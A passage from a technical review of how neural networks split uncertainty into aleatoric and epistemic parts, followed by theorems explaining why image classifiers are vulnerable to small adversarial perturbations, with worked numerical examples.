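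Training such a network is awkward because the data contain labels, not second-order distributions. If the loss is the average log loss over predictions drawn from the Dirichlet, replacing the Dirichlet with its mean never raises the loss and usually lowers it, because log loss is convex. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the spread towards zero, and a penalty has to keep the distribution wide. This is consistent with the criticism, which Jiménez and colleagues collect from earlier analyses, that regularisation largely determines the epistemic estimates of evidential networks, so the estimates are meaningful only relative to each other.

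### Two ways to split the total

Let $q_1,\dots,q_M$ be the predictions of $M$ members, or of $M$ samples from a posterior, and let $\bar q$ be their ordinary average. The most common measures use entropy, $H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$, and split the entropy of the average as follows:

$$H(\bar q)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(q_m\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

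The aleatoric term is the expected entropy, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which member was right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q_m\|\bar q)=\sum_y q_m(y)\log\frac{q_m(y)}{\bar q(y)}$ measures how far a member's prediction $q_m$ is from the average prediction $\bar q$. Its mean over the members equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member is right would reduce uncertainty about the label.

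The variance version, which *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops, treats each class $c$ separately:

$$\bar q(c)\,(1-\bar q(c))=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m q_m(c)\,(1-q_m(c))}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (q_m(c)-\bar q(c))^2}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Suppose one member predicts $(0.9,0.1)$ and another predicts $(0.1,0.9)$. Their average is $(0.5,0.5)$, with entropy $\log2=0.693$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Each member has entropy

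$$-0.9\log0.9-0.1\log0.1=0.325 ,$$

so the aleatoric term is 0.325 and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. The table compares this pair with two pairs whose members agree.

| Predictions of the two members | Entropy: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Variance: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
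| $(0.5,0.5)$ twice | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| $(0.01,0.99)$ twice | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 |

Now let the correct label in the last row be the first class. Both members give 0.99 to the wrong class, so each has a log loss of $-\log0.01=4.6$. The epistemic term is still zero, and the aleatoric term is very small too. A hundred members with the same error would give the same values. Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, because both formulas use only the members' outputs, not the true label. This limits what we can learn about adversarial examples by measuring disagreement, since separately trained networks often give the same wrong label to the same altered image.

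The softmax also shrinks the measured disagreement between members when they are confident. Suppose two members' log-odds for a class lie one unit above and one unit below a midpoint. If the midpoint corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the members predict 0.73 and 0.27, and the epistemic variance is 0.053. If it corresponds to 0.99, they predict 0.996 and 0.973, and the variance is 0.00013, about 400 times smaller, although the log-odds differ by the same amount.

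### Mutual information and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that measures of uncertainty should have and checked whether the entropy measures have them. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner is completely ignorant. They represent ignorance about a two-class problem by a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Total uncertainty is then one bit, of which 0.72 bits count as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty instead reaches its maximum of one bit for a learner who seems to know more, because that learner is sure the label is deterministic but considers both classes equally likely.

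Mutual information measures disagreement between candidate predictions. Under a uniform distribution, many candidates lie close to the average of one half, so they add little to the measure. This behaviour is reasonable if the purpose is to find inputs where one more fact would settle the label, but it makes mutual information a misleading measure of ignorance.

They also argue that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a distribution shifts without changing width. Mutual information does change, but by less than they report. It is 0.039 bits for a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7. When the range moves to 0.45–0.85, direct calculation gives 0.043 bits, whereas they print 0.08.

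Their claim that mutual information can fall when a distribution spreads out around the same mean also seems to be wrong. The entropy of the average prediction depends only on the mean, so it stays fixed. Entropy is concave, so spreading the predictions can only lower their expected entropy. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it can only grow. Their example compares distributions with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

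Grünefeld and colleagues repeat this claim and prefer the variance split because, they argue, it avoids the violations. It passes the shift test, since shifting a distribution doesn't change its variance. But like entropy, it fails the ignorance test, because the uniform distribution has a variance of 0.083, while even odds on 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25.

A separate problem is that the aleatoric term averages over the learner's current beliefs, so it can be wrong when those beliefs are. Wimmer and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two standard image sets. The noise in the labels did not depend on how many images they used, yet in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate began high and fell as the sample grew. In another test they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels and smaller. Accuracy fell sharply, but in most cases the epistemic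 estimate stayed very low. That result is a less serious problem for the measure, because uncertainty from lost detail is aleatoric relative to the shrunken image.

### When bias looks like noise

Jiménez and colleagues tested the measures on a regression problem whose true function they knew. Inputs $x$ lie between 0 and 1, and the outputs are

$$y=\sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big)+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,x^4).$$

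Below $x=0.4$ the function oscillates rapidly, with almost no noise near the left edge. Above 0.4 it is smooth but noisy. An accurate method should therefore report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

Each network in their deep ensemble outputs a mean $\hat f(x)$ and a noise variance $s(x)$, and training minimises the Gaussian log loss. For a fixed $\hat f$, the expected loss at $x$ is, up to a constant,

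$$\frac{\sigma^2(x)+(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2}{2s(x)}+\frac12\log s(x),$$

where $f$ is the true function and $\sigma^2$ the true noise variance. The minimum lies at

$$s(x)=\sigma^2(x)+(f(x)-\hat f(x))^2 .$$

The network thus adds its squared error to its estimate of the noise. At $x=0.1$ the true noise variance is 0.0001. If regularisation has smoothed away an oscillation and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.2501, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 instead of 0.01.

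All the ensemble's members missed the oscillations on the left of the range in similar ways, so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was far too high and the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low. Someone reading these estimates would conclude that more data could not help, when the problem was a poorly fitted function.

Deep ensembles may not fully measure even the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from variation between trained predictors. Every member is trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflects procedural uncertainty but not data uncertainty. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 training sets from the true distribution and trained 10 networks on each. The variance among these 200 networks is the reference. The table gives average epistemic variances over the test inputs.

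| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |

They conclude that the methods systematically underestimate the reference. Their averages support this for ensembles and dropout, but the averages for the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are many times higher than the reference. They attribute the high Bayesian values on small samples to a failure to learn the function. If so, a method that is exact in the limit offers little assurance when the run is finite or the prior over weights is poor.

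### Two theorems on ensemble disagreement

In the two-region example of the previous section, a hidden bit determines the labels in a region with no training data. Young uses the version with 10% label noise to show that successful training can remove the disagreement an ensemble is supposed to measure. The true epistemic uncertainty in this version is 0.368 nats. An ensemble that sampled the two values of the hidden bit faithfully would match the first row of the entropy table, with half of its members predicting $(0.9,0.1)$ and half predicting $(0.1,0.9)$.

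Log loss does not reward such an ensemble. When nobody can know the bit, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is $(0.5,0.5)$, so every well-trained member gives that answer and the ensemble reports an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The class of predictors contains the correct Bayesian prediction, and that prediction is the only one with the lowest expected loss.
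- As training continues, every random start leads to that prediction.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when the members agree.

In an experiment with eight small networks, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Total entropy can still be correct in this case, because the average prediction is one half, which is the right value, but the split assigns almost all of that entropy to the aleatoric term.

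These assumptions fit networks trained across many small problems drawn from a known prior, where the loss rewards the hedged answer. An ordinary image classifier trains on one fixed dataset, which many different settings of the weights may fit perfectly. Young studies a linear version of that situation, with more weights than training examples, no noise, and gradient descent from random starting weights of standard deviation $\alpha$. Training fixes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions, each member keeps its starting values. The ensemble's variance at a new input $x$ is

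$$\alpha^2\,\|P_Nx\|^2 ,$$

where $P_Nx$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside the span of the training inputs. If the prior over the true weights has standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction, the exact Bayesian variance is $\tau^2\|P_Nx\|^2$. The ensemble is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, so a starting scale ten times too small gives 1% of the correct variance. Experiments with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

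Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. This is too strong in the linear case, where both variances contain the factor $\|P_Nx\|^2$, so with this prior the ensemble ranks inputs correctly and only the scale is wrong. A ranking is enough to compare adversarial inputs with ordinary ones, but not to decide how much disagreement should count as alarming. The two theorems cover opposite extremes, and neither determines what happens in a deep ensemble trained for a limited time on real images.

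Calibration tests do not settle whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is right. Across many draws of the hidden bit, half the labels in Young's unseen region are 1, so a prediction of one half is calibrated. In any single draw, 90% of the labels there are the same, so that prediction is miscalibrated. *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) gives a Gaussian example. In the model, an unknown mean $\theta$ follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and each observation follows $\mathcal N(\theta,1)$, so the prediction for a single observation is $\mathcal N(0,2)$. If the true $\theta$ is 0.5, only 31% of observations fall below zero, where the model predicted 50%. The model fails the test even though its prior gave the true value a high probability density. A better check is to draw $\theta$ repeatedly from the prior, simulate a whole test set from each draw, and see whether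 the observed calibration error is typical of the simulated ones.

### Whether the two components separate in practice

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on the much smaller CIFAR-10. If the entropy split works, some images should have high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, and others the reverse. They found few such images. For all twelve methods that give a second-order distribution, the rank correlation between the two components on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means both rank the images identically. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

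Some correlation is unavoidable, because images that people find ambiguous are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues used human disagreement about labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most, though with a different decomposition. They also found a pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, one from the output of an ordinary network and the other from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The high correlations are therefore not inevitable on this dataset.

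The effect of softmax on confident members may explain part of the result. If members' scores differ by about the same amount on every image, the epistemic term, like the aleatoric term, will be large near a probability of one half and small near 0 or 1.

More elaborate methods were also little better than an ordinary single network at predicting which classifications were wrong. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Most methods scored within 0.014 of the single network. Evidential networks did better, but lost their advantage when compared at similar classification accuracy.

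The benchmark covers only two classification datasets and networks fully trained on plenty of data, so the components might separate better when data are scarce. The correlations were also measured on ordinary photographs, so the epistemic term alone could still rise sharply on some unusual class of inputs, as the hypothesis about adversarial examples predicts.

### Deriving the measures from a risk

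In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown reply to the dispute over axioms. They argue that nobody needs to postulate measures of uncertainty, because the measures follow from a choice of loss and a description of how one will use the model. Ordinary risk draws labels from the true distribution $p$ and scores the model's prediction. *Subjective risk* exchanges the roles: it draws labels from the model and scores $p$ as if it were the prediction. It is therefore large when the model expects outcomes that are very unlikely in reality. Let $\theta$ stand for the uncertain parameters and $\bar q$ for the average of the predictions $q_\theta$. For log loss,

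$$\mathbb E_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim q_\theta}[-\log p(y)]=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta[\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,\bar q)]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta[H(q_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

The last two terms are the same as those in the entropy split. The same derivation with squared loss gives the variance split. On this view, entropy and variance measures behave differently because they come from different losses, and neither has to satisfy an independently proposed list of axioms.

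The derivation also shows that the usual total leaves out the bias. Take the two members that both predict $(0.01,0.99)$, and let the true distribution be $(0.9,0.1)$. The subjective risk is

$$-0.01\log0.9-0.99\log0.1=2.281 .$$

The aleatoric term is 0.056, the epistemic term is zero, and the bias is 2.225, or 98% of the total. The first two terms can be computed from the model alone, but the bias also requires $p$, which is why Alamri and colleagues describe it as generally an oracle quantity.

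Whether disagreement between ensemble members counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on how one uses the ensemble. If a randomly chosen member makes the predictions, the 0.368 nats in the first example are uncertainty about which member that will be. If the average of both members makes the predictions, the same 0.368 nats become part of the average's entropy of 0.693 nats, and no separate epistemic term remains. Alamri and colleagues also decompose the ensemble's risk over different training sets, and there the disagreement term has a minus sign, as useful diversity.

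This answers the complaint that the measures are arbitrary, but not the objections about estimation, because the formula takes the distribution over $\theta$ as given. If the ensemble members differ only in their random starts, or if training has made them all spread probability across outcomes in the same way, the epistemic term describes that ensemble and may be a poor measure of the uncertainty the data leave. No measure computed from the model itself includes its bias.

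Researchers can measure a network's error directly on adversarial examples, even though the network has no labels for them. The attacker starts from a labelled image and keeps the change too small to alter its label, so researchers know the right answer.

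## Theorems linking limited data and learning rules to adversarial error

Researchers can use attacks to measure how often a network errs, but not to find out why. To isolate a cause, mathematicians choose a data distribution or training rule simple enough to analyse, then prove that small changes to the input must produce errors. The causes they have studied this way are limited data, small networks, gradient training, wrong labels, limited computing power and the geometry of high-dimensional space.

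### Too few training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared how many examples a learner needs with and without an adversary in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $x=y\theta+\sigma h$, where $h$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. The unknown vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have typical size 1. The noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. When $d$ is large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from all the coordinates.

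A simple learner averages its label-weighted examples, $w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, and predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. After training on one example, the score $y\,w^\top x$ of a new input has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of about $c^2d$. If $c$ is small enough, the error stays below 1% for any $d$.

An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers this score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The errors in $w$ largely cancel in the score, but they cannot cancel in a sum of absolute values. Each coordinate of $w$ contains noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so for small $n$ the attacker lowers the score by an amount of order

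$$\varepsilon\,d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=\frac{c\,\varepsilon\,d^{5/4}}{\sqrt n},$$

a term that also appears in the compact derivation in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). The score stays positive only if this amount is below $d$, which requires $n$ of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

For example, let $d=3{,}072$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be $\pm1$, and set $\sigma=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The attack is small compared with the noise, and half the size that would make the two classes indistinguishable even to someone who knew $\theta$. After one training example, the learner misclassifies about 0.05% of ordinary inputs and 98% of attacked ones. Its error on attacked inputs falls to 26% after four examples and 0.9% after eight.

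Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can avoid the gap. Suppose $\theta$ itself comes from a standard Gaussian. Given the training sample, a new positive example then follows a Gaussian with some mean $\bar z$, and a new negative example follows the same Gaussian centred on $-\bar z$. An attacker who knows the sample can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes now have the same distribution, so every classifier errs half the time. The attack is legal if no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Each coordinate has standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. The learner therefore fails whenever

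$$n\le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a constant $c_2$. The necessary and sufficient sample sizes differ only by a factor of order $\log d$.

The same proof helps address whether fragility is uncertainty that the learner fails to represent. Suppose an exact Bayesian learner knows the prior and the noise level but assumes that nobody has tampered with the input. Its log-odds for a positive label are $2\bar z^\top x/\sigma'^2$, where $\sigma'$ is the standard deviation of a new example around $\bar z$. If this learner is right on 99% of ordinary inputs, its log-odds on attacked inputs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4.65, so it is right on half of them, with a median confidence of 96%. The learner correctly represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing its sample, but it still gives no warning of the attack because it has no model of the attacker.

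The fragility in this model comes from data uncertainty, and more examples remove it. The number needed depends on the data distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class vector with probability $\frac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example again suffices for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs about $\varepsilon^2d/\log d$ examples to withstand an attack, and above $\varepsilon=3\tau$ no amount of data is enough. A classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack with $\varepsilon<1$, so with this hypothesis class one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

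Schmidt and colleagues tested both ideas on real images. A fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A large network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images learned to classify its training images correctly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 47% under attack and about 87% without one. A shortage of data would produce this pattern. Another architecture or training method might still do better with the same images, since the lower bound applies to the Gaussian model and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it.

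### Networks too small to fit noise smoothly

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. If a classifier's score is 1 at some input and its Lipschitz constant is $L$, no input change shorter than $1/L$ can bring the score to zero, so a small constant guarantees robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small network cannot both have a small Lipschitz constant and fit noisy labels. Let $\sigma^2$ now be the average variance of the label given the input, and let a model with $p$ parameters fit $n$ training examples with a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$. Part of this fit must be to noise. With high probability, every such model then has

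$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol hides constants and logarithms. Their main condition is *isoperimetry*, which means that every function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant across most of the data. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres satisfy it, as do Gaussians and mixtures of such distributions.

The proof first estimates the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits random labels of $\pm1$. Isoperimetry makes the function nearly constant, so it can be close to $+1$ on many inputs or to $-1$ on many, but not both. For one of the two labels, it fits a single example with probability about $e^{-d/L^2}$. It therefore fits all $n$ examples with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the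 exponent. If $p$ is much less than $nd/L^2$, probably none of them fits all the examples.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If its images satisfied isoperimetry, a model with 1.5 million parameters that fitted the noise would have a Lipschitz constant of order 10, and reducing it to order 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that such a model exists by constructing one from smooth bumps, one around each training point, with a total of $n(d+1)$ parameters.

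This theorem is about the hypothesis class. A class with too few parameters contains no smooth function that fits the noisy data. The bound does not apply to a learner that stops training before it fits the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. More fundamentally, a Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so a large constant does not prove that typical images have adversarial neighbours.

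In a discussion they call "highly speculative", Bubeck and Sellke compared the bound with an earlier experiment on handwritten digits. In that experiment, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the bound predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. The order of magnitude is encouraging, but the prediction depends on the effective dimension, which nobody knows well.

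Later theorems drop some of the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any bounded distribution. Without isoperimetry the bound loses the factor $\sqrt d$, so it is very weak for a network with more parameters than examples. They also proved that in the worst case any function that fits noisy data has a Lipschitz constant of order $n^{1/d}$ or more, however many parameters it has. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so this second bound matters only when the sample is exponentially large in the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to a family of losses that includes those common in classification.

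### Gradient training and the margin

A large enough network can represent a robust classifier, but training may not find it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of units $\max\{0,z\}$, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They used an earlier result about what happens once such a network classifies all its training examples correctly. Further training on the logistic loss then moves the direction of its weights towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of the squared weights, subject to a score of at least 1 on the correct side for every example. Such a point need not be the minimum.

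For a linear classifier, small weights and robustness go together, but Vardi and colleagues give an example of networks in which they conflict. The training set has $d$ points, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$, each with a single non-zero coordinate equal to $\sqrt d$. Both networks below have one hidden unit per training point and give every point a score equal to its label.

- In the robust network, each unit has weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of $-1$. Only one unit is active at each training point, and the others switch on only after a change of length $\sqrt d/2$.
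- In the fragile network, each unit has weights $x_j/d$ and no bias. Its weights are smaller, so the minimisation prefers it. But every training point lies exactly where all the other units switch on. An attacker who takes a small step towards every point of the opposite class activates half of the units a little, and their outputs add up.

A change of length $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ takes the fragile network's score from $1$ to $-1$ in any dimension $d$. In 3,072 dimensions, the robust network withstands changes of length up to 27.7.

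The general theorem covers $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles to each other. For every network that satisfies the conditions, a step of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ along the single direction $\sum_i y_ix_i$, with its sign set by the label, flips the prediction on every training point, regardless of the network's width or starting weights. The theorem requires fewer training points than dimensions and applies only to training points. In experiments on random data, Vardi and colleagues found that the same direction still flipped at least 92% of the points when there were as many as $d^{1.5}$, and that widths from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

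Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs. Their data consist of $k$ Gaussian clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles. Each cluster has one label, and neither label is rare. They proved three things about the same setting:

- Some network classifies almost all inputs correctly and withstands any change of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.
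- Gradient flow leads to a network that also classifies new inputs correctly, given an average of at least $\ln^2 d$ training examples per cluster, which is about 64 in 3,072 dimensions.
- A change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips the trained network's prediction on almost every new input.

Near each input, the robust network responds only to the direction of that input's cluster, whereas the trained network responds to the directions of all $k$ clusters, as a linear classifier would. An attacker can therefore combine all of these directions in one perturbation. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would be robust on tight clusters of this kind, so the data contain enough information for robust classification.

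More examples do not help here, at least up to the very large sample sizes that the theorem covers. A larger network does not help either, so the number of parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's bound requires may be necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The training rule causes the error. Like the estimation bias described earlier, the error is systematic and recurs with retraining, but it barely raises ordinary risk. The optimisation term in Hartmann and Richter's decomposition, which measures how far the trained model's training loss exceeds that of the best model in the class, does not explain the error, because the training loss goes to zero.

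The adversarial direction depends on the cluster centres, not on the network's starting weights, so an attack on one trained network also works on another, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed in practice. In an ensemble of such networks, most would switch to the wrong label together. They would therefore disagree little about the label, even though the robust network fits the same data and gives a different one.

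These theorems apply to idealised networks, and their bounds take effect only in very high dimensions. For small photographs with 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' assumptions allow at most nine clusters, even if the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and a typical input lies a distance of 1 from its centre. With $k=9$, the factor $\sqrt k$ that separates the two networks is 3, and the unstated constant in the bound could outweigh it. The theorems establish a mechanism, but they do not predict how fragile a network for such photographs will be.

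### Fitting wrong labels

In Frei and colleagues' setting every label is correct. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argued in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, using theory and experiments, that wrong labels can also make a network fragile. Deep networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on test data, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. It is benign for ordinary risk because the network may err only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example, but an attacker can move other inputs into those regions.

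Suppose that annotators mislabel 1% of 50,000 examples at random and that a network fits them all. Take a group of inputs that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other and together have a probability of 1%. The group receives about 500 training examples, five of them mislabelled on average. The chance that it receives no mislabelled example is

$$(1-0.01\times0.01)^{50{,}000}\approx e^{-5}\approx0.7\% .$$

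In every other case, each input in the group lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point that the network gets wrong. More data makes this outcome more likely, so in this setting additional noisy data makes the network more fragile as long as it keeps fitting every label.

The theorem's weak point is its premise about groups. Two different photographs almost never lie within a typical $\varepsilon$ of each other, so a mislabelled photograph can affect others only if the network's error extends well beyond that distance. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theorem and shows that the inductive bias of a function class can make the damage much worse. In its experiments, human annotators' mistakes harmed robustness less than random label errors did.

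Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR, and found that adversarially trained networks do not fit some of them. Both findings are consistent with the theory. They also report that removing the wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust, so label noise cannot be the whole explanation.

### Limits on computation

A learner may have enough data and a suitable hypothesis class and still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner allowed exponential time can find one from relatively few examples. They also constructed a task that a linear rule solves easily on ordinary inputs, and for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient method of a certain type can find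 one.

Learning is restricted to *statistical query* methods, which use approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. Most forms of gradient descent fit this description. On the constructed task, the linear rule must depend on a signal that a small change can erase. The data also contain a robust signal, but it is too well hidden to detect from approximate averages.

The first result is compatible with that of Schmidt and colleagues, because "relatively few" means a number that grows polynomially with the dimension, as $\sqrt d$ does. The two papers differ more in emphasis. Schmidt and colleagues regard a factor of $\sqrt d$ as a serious obstacle in practice, whereas Bubeck and colleagues are interested in the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. Bubeck and colleagues use a constructed task to prove that computation can be the bottleneck, but it is unknown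 whether recognising objects in photographs has the same structure.

### Distance to the nearest error in high dimensions

Other theorems concern the distance from a typical input to the nearest error of a given classifier. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies this distance for data on concentric spheres.

Let inputs be uniform on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and let a classifier err on 1% of them. Among all regions of a given size on a sphere, a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes, has the fewest points close to it. A cap is thus the arrangement of errors that is hardest for an attacker to reach. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx0.018$, so the cap that contains the top 1% begins at a height of

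$$\frac{2.326}{\sqrt{3{,}072}}\approx0.042$$

above the equator. Every point between the equator and the cap is within about 0.042 of an error. Half of all points therefore lie in the cap or within that distance of it, and for errors of any other shape the share is at least as large. Two random points are typically 1.41 apart, so the necessary change is about 3% of that distance.

Lowering the error rate helps little. With one error in a million, the distance rises only to 0.086. To keep half of all points at least 0.14 from any error, a tenth of the typical distance between points, the error rate would have to be about $2\times10^{-15}$. In this setting, any uncertainty that leaves a small ordinary error also leaves most inputs close to an error, regardless of what causes the errors.

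In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to classes on a sphere or a cube whose points are not too concentrated in any small region. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed instead that a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise. Most inputs in the noise space are then close to an error, and because the function is smooth, the corresponding images are also close to each other.

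Real images may not satisfy the premises. They occupy a small part of the space of all pixel values, and the dimension of that part may be far lower than that of the full space. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet. On a unit sphere in 40 dimensions, the change of 0.042 in the example becomes about 0.37, which is no longer small. This comparison is rough because the effect also depends on the scale and curvature of the set on which the images lie.

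Classes can also be far enough apart for a classifier to make almost no errors. Frei and colleagues study high-dimensional clusters with Gaussian noise, where a robust network still exists because its error rate is extremely small. The cap argument doesn't apply to this network because its error region is too small.

Schmidt and colleagues also object that the bounds of Fawzi and colleagues apply to every classifier, and therefore to human vision. People recognise most adversarial images without difficulty, so a bound that applies equally to people and networks cannot explain the difference between them. These objections do not show that networks should be robust on real images. An attacker can leave the set of natural images, and the geometric theorems do not cover errors outside it.

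Random noise rarely causes such errors, as the linear example earlier showed. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that if an input lies near a flat decision boundary, the probability of random noise pushing it across the boundary falls exponentially with the dimension. They also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and small attacks caused errors on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to five times the length of the successful attack. The networks misclassified any of the changed versions for only 2.6% of the images.

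With changes of up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%. A single flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions would let 2,000 such random changes fool the network on only about three images in 100,000. Either the real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack often missed the nearest error. The theory is right that random noise is a poor detector, but its flat boundary only approximates a real one.

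### Networks with random weights

Fragility may not require training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the kind most often used for images, with the random weights they have before training. For an input $x$ with $d$ entries, most of them not close to zero, a change of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ reverses the network's output with probability at least 0.95. When $d$ is 3,072, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1.8%. A single step of gradient descent is enough to find the change. Earlier theorems covered fully connected networks or gave larger distances for convolutional ones.

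The proof has three parts. With high probability the output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$, the gradient there is at least some constant $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Along a path of that length that always follows the gradient, the output therefore moves by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

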